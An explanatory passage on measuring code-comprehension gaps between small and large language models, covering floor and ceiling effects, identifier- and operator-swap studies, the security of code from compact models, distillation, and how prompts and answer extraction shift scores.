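A test can't properly measure the gap between two models when one model's score is close to chance (a floor effect) or close to 100% (a ceiling effect). Both effects occur in the test by Marinov and colleagues, where a model decides whether a program breaks the stated rules of a small language. The table shows accuracy in percent when operators have their usual meanings. The short programs have a median length of 19 lines, and the long ones, which are randomly generated, have a median length of 786.

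| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Ministral 3 3B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs, immediate answer | 44 | 70 | 61 | 90 |
| Short programs, reasoning first | 32 | 99 | 94 | 99 |
| Long programs, reasoning first | 20 | 73 | 55 | 88 |

With reasoning, the two Ministral models are 33 points apart on long programs, where neither is near 100%, but only 5 points apart on short ones. An evaluator who tested only short programs might conclude that size hardly matters. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scores 20% on long programs, barely above the 17% that random answers would score, so any further loss would be hard to detect.

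As in the renaming tests, a small model can look more robust than it is because its accuracy is already close to chance. When Marinov and colleagues stated the rules in a more detailed notation and asked for an immediate answer, exchanging the meanings of operators lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's accuracy from 92% to 71%. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 23% to 28%, but random answers would score 18%. The 32B model was still far more accurate after the exchange.

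Easier questions keep a small model from scoring near the minimum, but the large model may then score near the maximum, so an evaluator should try out questions of varying difficulty beforehand. Near-maximum scores are a particular risk when the questions cover only tasks that both models solved.

### A 3B model that matched a 32B model

In the completion test by Thangarajah and colleagues, two models from the same family had nearly equal generation scores. On 1,033 missing lines of HumanEval solutions, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 64.7% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 64.8%, a difference of one task.

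Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the 3B model matches the 32B one, but they don't say how small a difference counts as a match, and they report no confidence interval. They also don't report how often only one of the two succeeded. For the 3B model and a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, only one succeeded on about 36% of the tasks in a subset of 833. (The paper calls the underlying figures shares of solvable tasks, but they fit its other results only as shares of all tasks.) If the 3B and 32B models disagreed as often, the 90% confidence interval for their difference would be about ±3.1 points, slightly too wide to show that they are within 3 points of each other. The true interval is probably wider, because the 1,033 lines come from only 164 functions and aren't independent.

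The tie also depends on the prompt. One worked example lowered the 3B model's score to 56.8%, because the model copied the example's indentation and code patterns instead of completing the line. The 32B model improved with more examples, gaining 3.8 points with four. In a related experiment, Thangarajah and colleagues examined 178 tasks that the 3B model failed only when given an example. It had copied the example's indentation in 52% of them and its content in 28%. Copying content suggests that the model relied on surface patterns, but copying indentation may be only a formatting fault. One example also lowered the 480B model's score by 4 points, so small models aren't the only ones affected.

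Formatting errors may have contributed to the tie. The tasks that only the 3B model solved, and the 480B model failed, were mostly simple `return` statements that the larger model indented wrongly. If the 32B model made similar mistakes, its score understates its ability to write the code.

The two models no longer matched overall on harder completions from programming contests. The 32B model was well ahead on missing blocks of Python and on library calls, as an earlier section described. It also completed 15.3% of Python control-flow expressions, against 0.7% for the 3B model. On missing blocks of Java, though, the 3B model scored 18.9% and the 32B model 18.0%. The two models therefore perform similarly on some kinds of completion, but not on writing code in general.

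Thangarajah and colleagues did not test comprehension, so their study can't show whether the two models understand the code equally well. In the tests by Marinov and colleagues, the same two models were 26 to 69 points apart on short programs with the usual meanings, depending on the notation and on whether the models reasoned first. The gap is large, but it comes from different programs and an unfamiliar task. A proper test would ask both models about the HumanEval functions whose missing lines they had both filled in correctly.

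### When larger models did worse

Some older evidence seems to contradict the idea that larger models understand code better. Python lets a programmer exchange the names of its built-in functions:

```python
len, max = max, len

def largest(xs):
    "Return the largest item in xs"
    return len(xs)
```

The first line swaps `len` and `max`, so `len` now finds the largest item, `max` counts the items, and the function is correct. A reader who missed the swap would expect `max(xs)`. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) built 1,000 such cases from real functions. They compared the probability that models assigned to the correct body with the probability assigned to the ordinary body, which the swap had made incorrect.

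Every model preferred the incorrect body in every case. In three families of general language models (OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT), the preference tended to grow stronger with size. Size made little difference in CodeGen, a family trained on code. The larger of two Codex models did better than the smaller, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The small models also had zero accuracy and were only less confident in their wrong answers, so this result doesn't show that they understood the exchange better. Like other comparisons of probabilities, the method favours ordinary-looking code, which a larger model is usually better at predicting. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct, Anthropic's two models scored 10% to 18%, and the larger one did better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below 4%.

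Later work hasn't settled whether the trend still holds. In *Do Large Language Models Recognize Python Identifier Swaps in their Generated Code?*, Chavan and Mondal (2024) tested three commercial chat models whose sizes are undisclosed, so their results can't show a trend with size. Two newer studies exchanged the meanings of operators instead of built-in functions. In the one by Marinov and colleagues, larger Qwen2.5-Coder models were more accurate with the exchanged meanings when they reasoned before answering.

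Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, found almost no benefit from size among ordinary open models. They asked models for the final values of a program's variables under stated rules. With the usual meanings and a prompt to reason first, Qwen2.5 14B scored 70%, Qwen2.5 32B 77% and Llama 3.3 70B 75%. When the operators' meanings were exchanged, the same models scored 2%, 8% and 3%. This task is much less forgiving than Marinov and colleagues' task, because reading a single operator in the usual way can make the answer wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 97%, so a language model can do the task.

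Neither study repeated the built-in test on several sizes of a current model family. Their results don't indicate that larger models are less accurate when familiar symbols change meaning, but they show that a much larger model can still fail almost completely.

### Compact models and the security of their code

Developers often have to choose between a company's flagship model and a cheaper, compact version. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families on 119 programming tasks in which an obvious solution can contain a security flaw. Each model wrote 100 programs per task from prompts that didn't mention security. One set of tests checked whether a program worked, and another attacked it.

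For each model, the researchers measured the gap between the rate of programs that worked and the rate of programs that were both working and secure. They compared this gap in 11 pairs of compact and flagship models, once with a single attempt per task and once with 50. In 13 of these 22 comparisons the difference wasn't statistically significant, which doesn't mean that the models were equal. The compact model had the larger gap in eight of the other nine.

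The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a smaller gap than the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro for single attempts. But the Flash model is six months newer, and in every family the newest flagship wrote more secure code than the oldest, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of age. The two newest DeepSeek models are a better comparison because they came out together. For single attempts, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote working code almost as often as V4 Pro, but its security gap was 5.9 points wider. With 50 attempts, the difference was no longer significant.

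The gap between the share of programs that work and the share that are also secure can make a weak model look safe, because programs that don't work don't add to it. Suppose 90% of one model's programs work and 60% both work and are secure, while the figures for another model are 40% and 20%. The second model has the smaller gap (20 points against 30), but half of its working programs are insecure, compared with a third of the first model's. GLM 4.7 Flash had nearly the same gap as its flagship only because it wrote less working code and less secure code. Comparing security among working programs, on tasks that both models can solve, would avoid this problem.

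These results fit the idea that two models can write working code about equally well and still differ in other ways. But they don't measure comprehension, since a model might write a flaw when the prompt doesn't mention security and still recognise it if asked. The compact models whose sizes are known have 27 to 284 billion parameters, so none is small by the 10 billion standard used here.

### Size, distillation or test format

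If a small model writes code as well as a large one but does worse on the questions, the gap may come from its size, from training on a larger model's answers, or from trouble with the question format. Testing each explanation requires a comparison that changes only that factor.

| Explanation | What to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A small and a large model, neither trained on another model's answers | Training data and method, questions, format |
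| Distillation | Two copies of one small model, one trained on a larger model's solutions and the other on human solutions | Size, problems, amount of training, questions, format |
| Format | The same two models with multiple-choice questions, written answers and yes-or-no questions | Models, programs, facts asked about |

If the gap appears only when the small model is the distilled copy, distillation is the likely cause. If it persists between undistilled models in every format, size is the better explanation, although a larger model trained on the same data also uses more computation. The causes can combine, so the best design tests distilled and undistilled models of both sizes in every format. Many evaluators could train two copies of a small model, though few can train a large one for this purpose.

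Some models trained on a stronger model's outputs improved at writing code but not at predicting what the code does, while others improved a great deal at prediction, so the existing evidence doesn't point to one cause. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, one of which DeepSeek had distilled by training it on the outputs of its large reasoning model. On their final-values task with the usual meanings, the ordinary model scored 27% and the distilled one scored 81%. But the ordinary model scored 70% when prompted to reason first. Most of the difference seems to have come from reasoning before answering, so any comparison of distilled models should hold that constant.

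The choice of prompt can widen or narrow the performance gap between small and large models. Marinov and colleagues found that, on short programs, asking for reasoning first narrowed the gap between the two Ministral models from 29 points to 5 but widened the gap between the 3B and 32B Qwen models from 26 to 67. A test with only one kind of prompt would have missed this. The comparison can also depend on the scoring measure. Qwen3-8B judged more pairs correctly than Claude Opus 4.8 but had a lower net score.

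Even the program that extracts the answers can create a large gap in scores. Singh scored the same outputs from one model on a set of mathematics problems using two rules for extracting the final answer, and got accuracies of 23.2% and 56.6%. A small model that follows instructions less reliably could lose many correct answers this way. An evaluator can measure this by adding questions in the same format that require no understanding of code, such as which option contains a particular word. If the small model often fails those too, at least part of the gap comes from the format.
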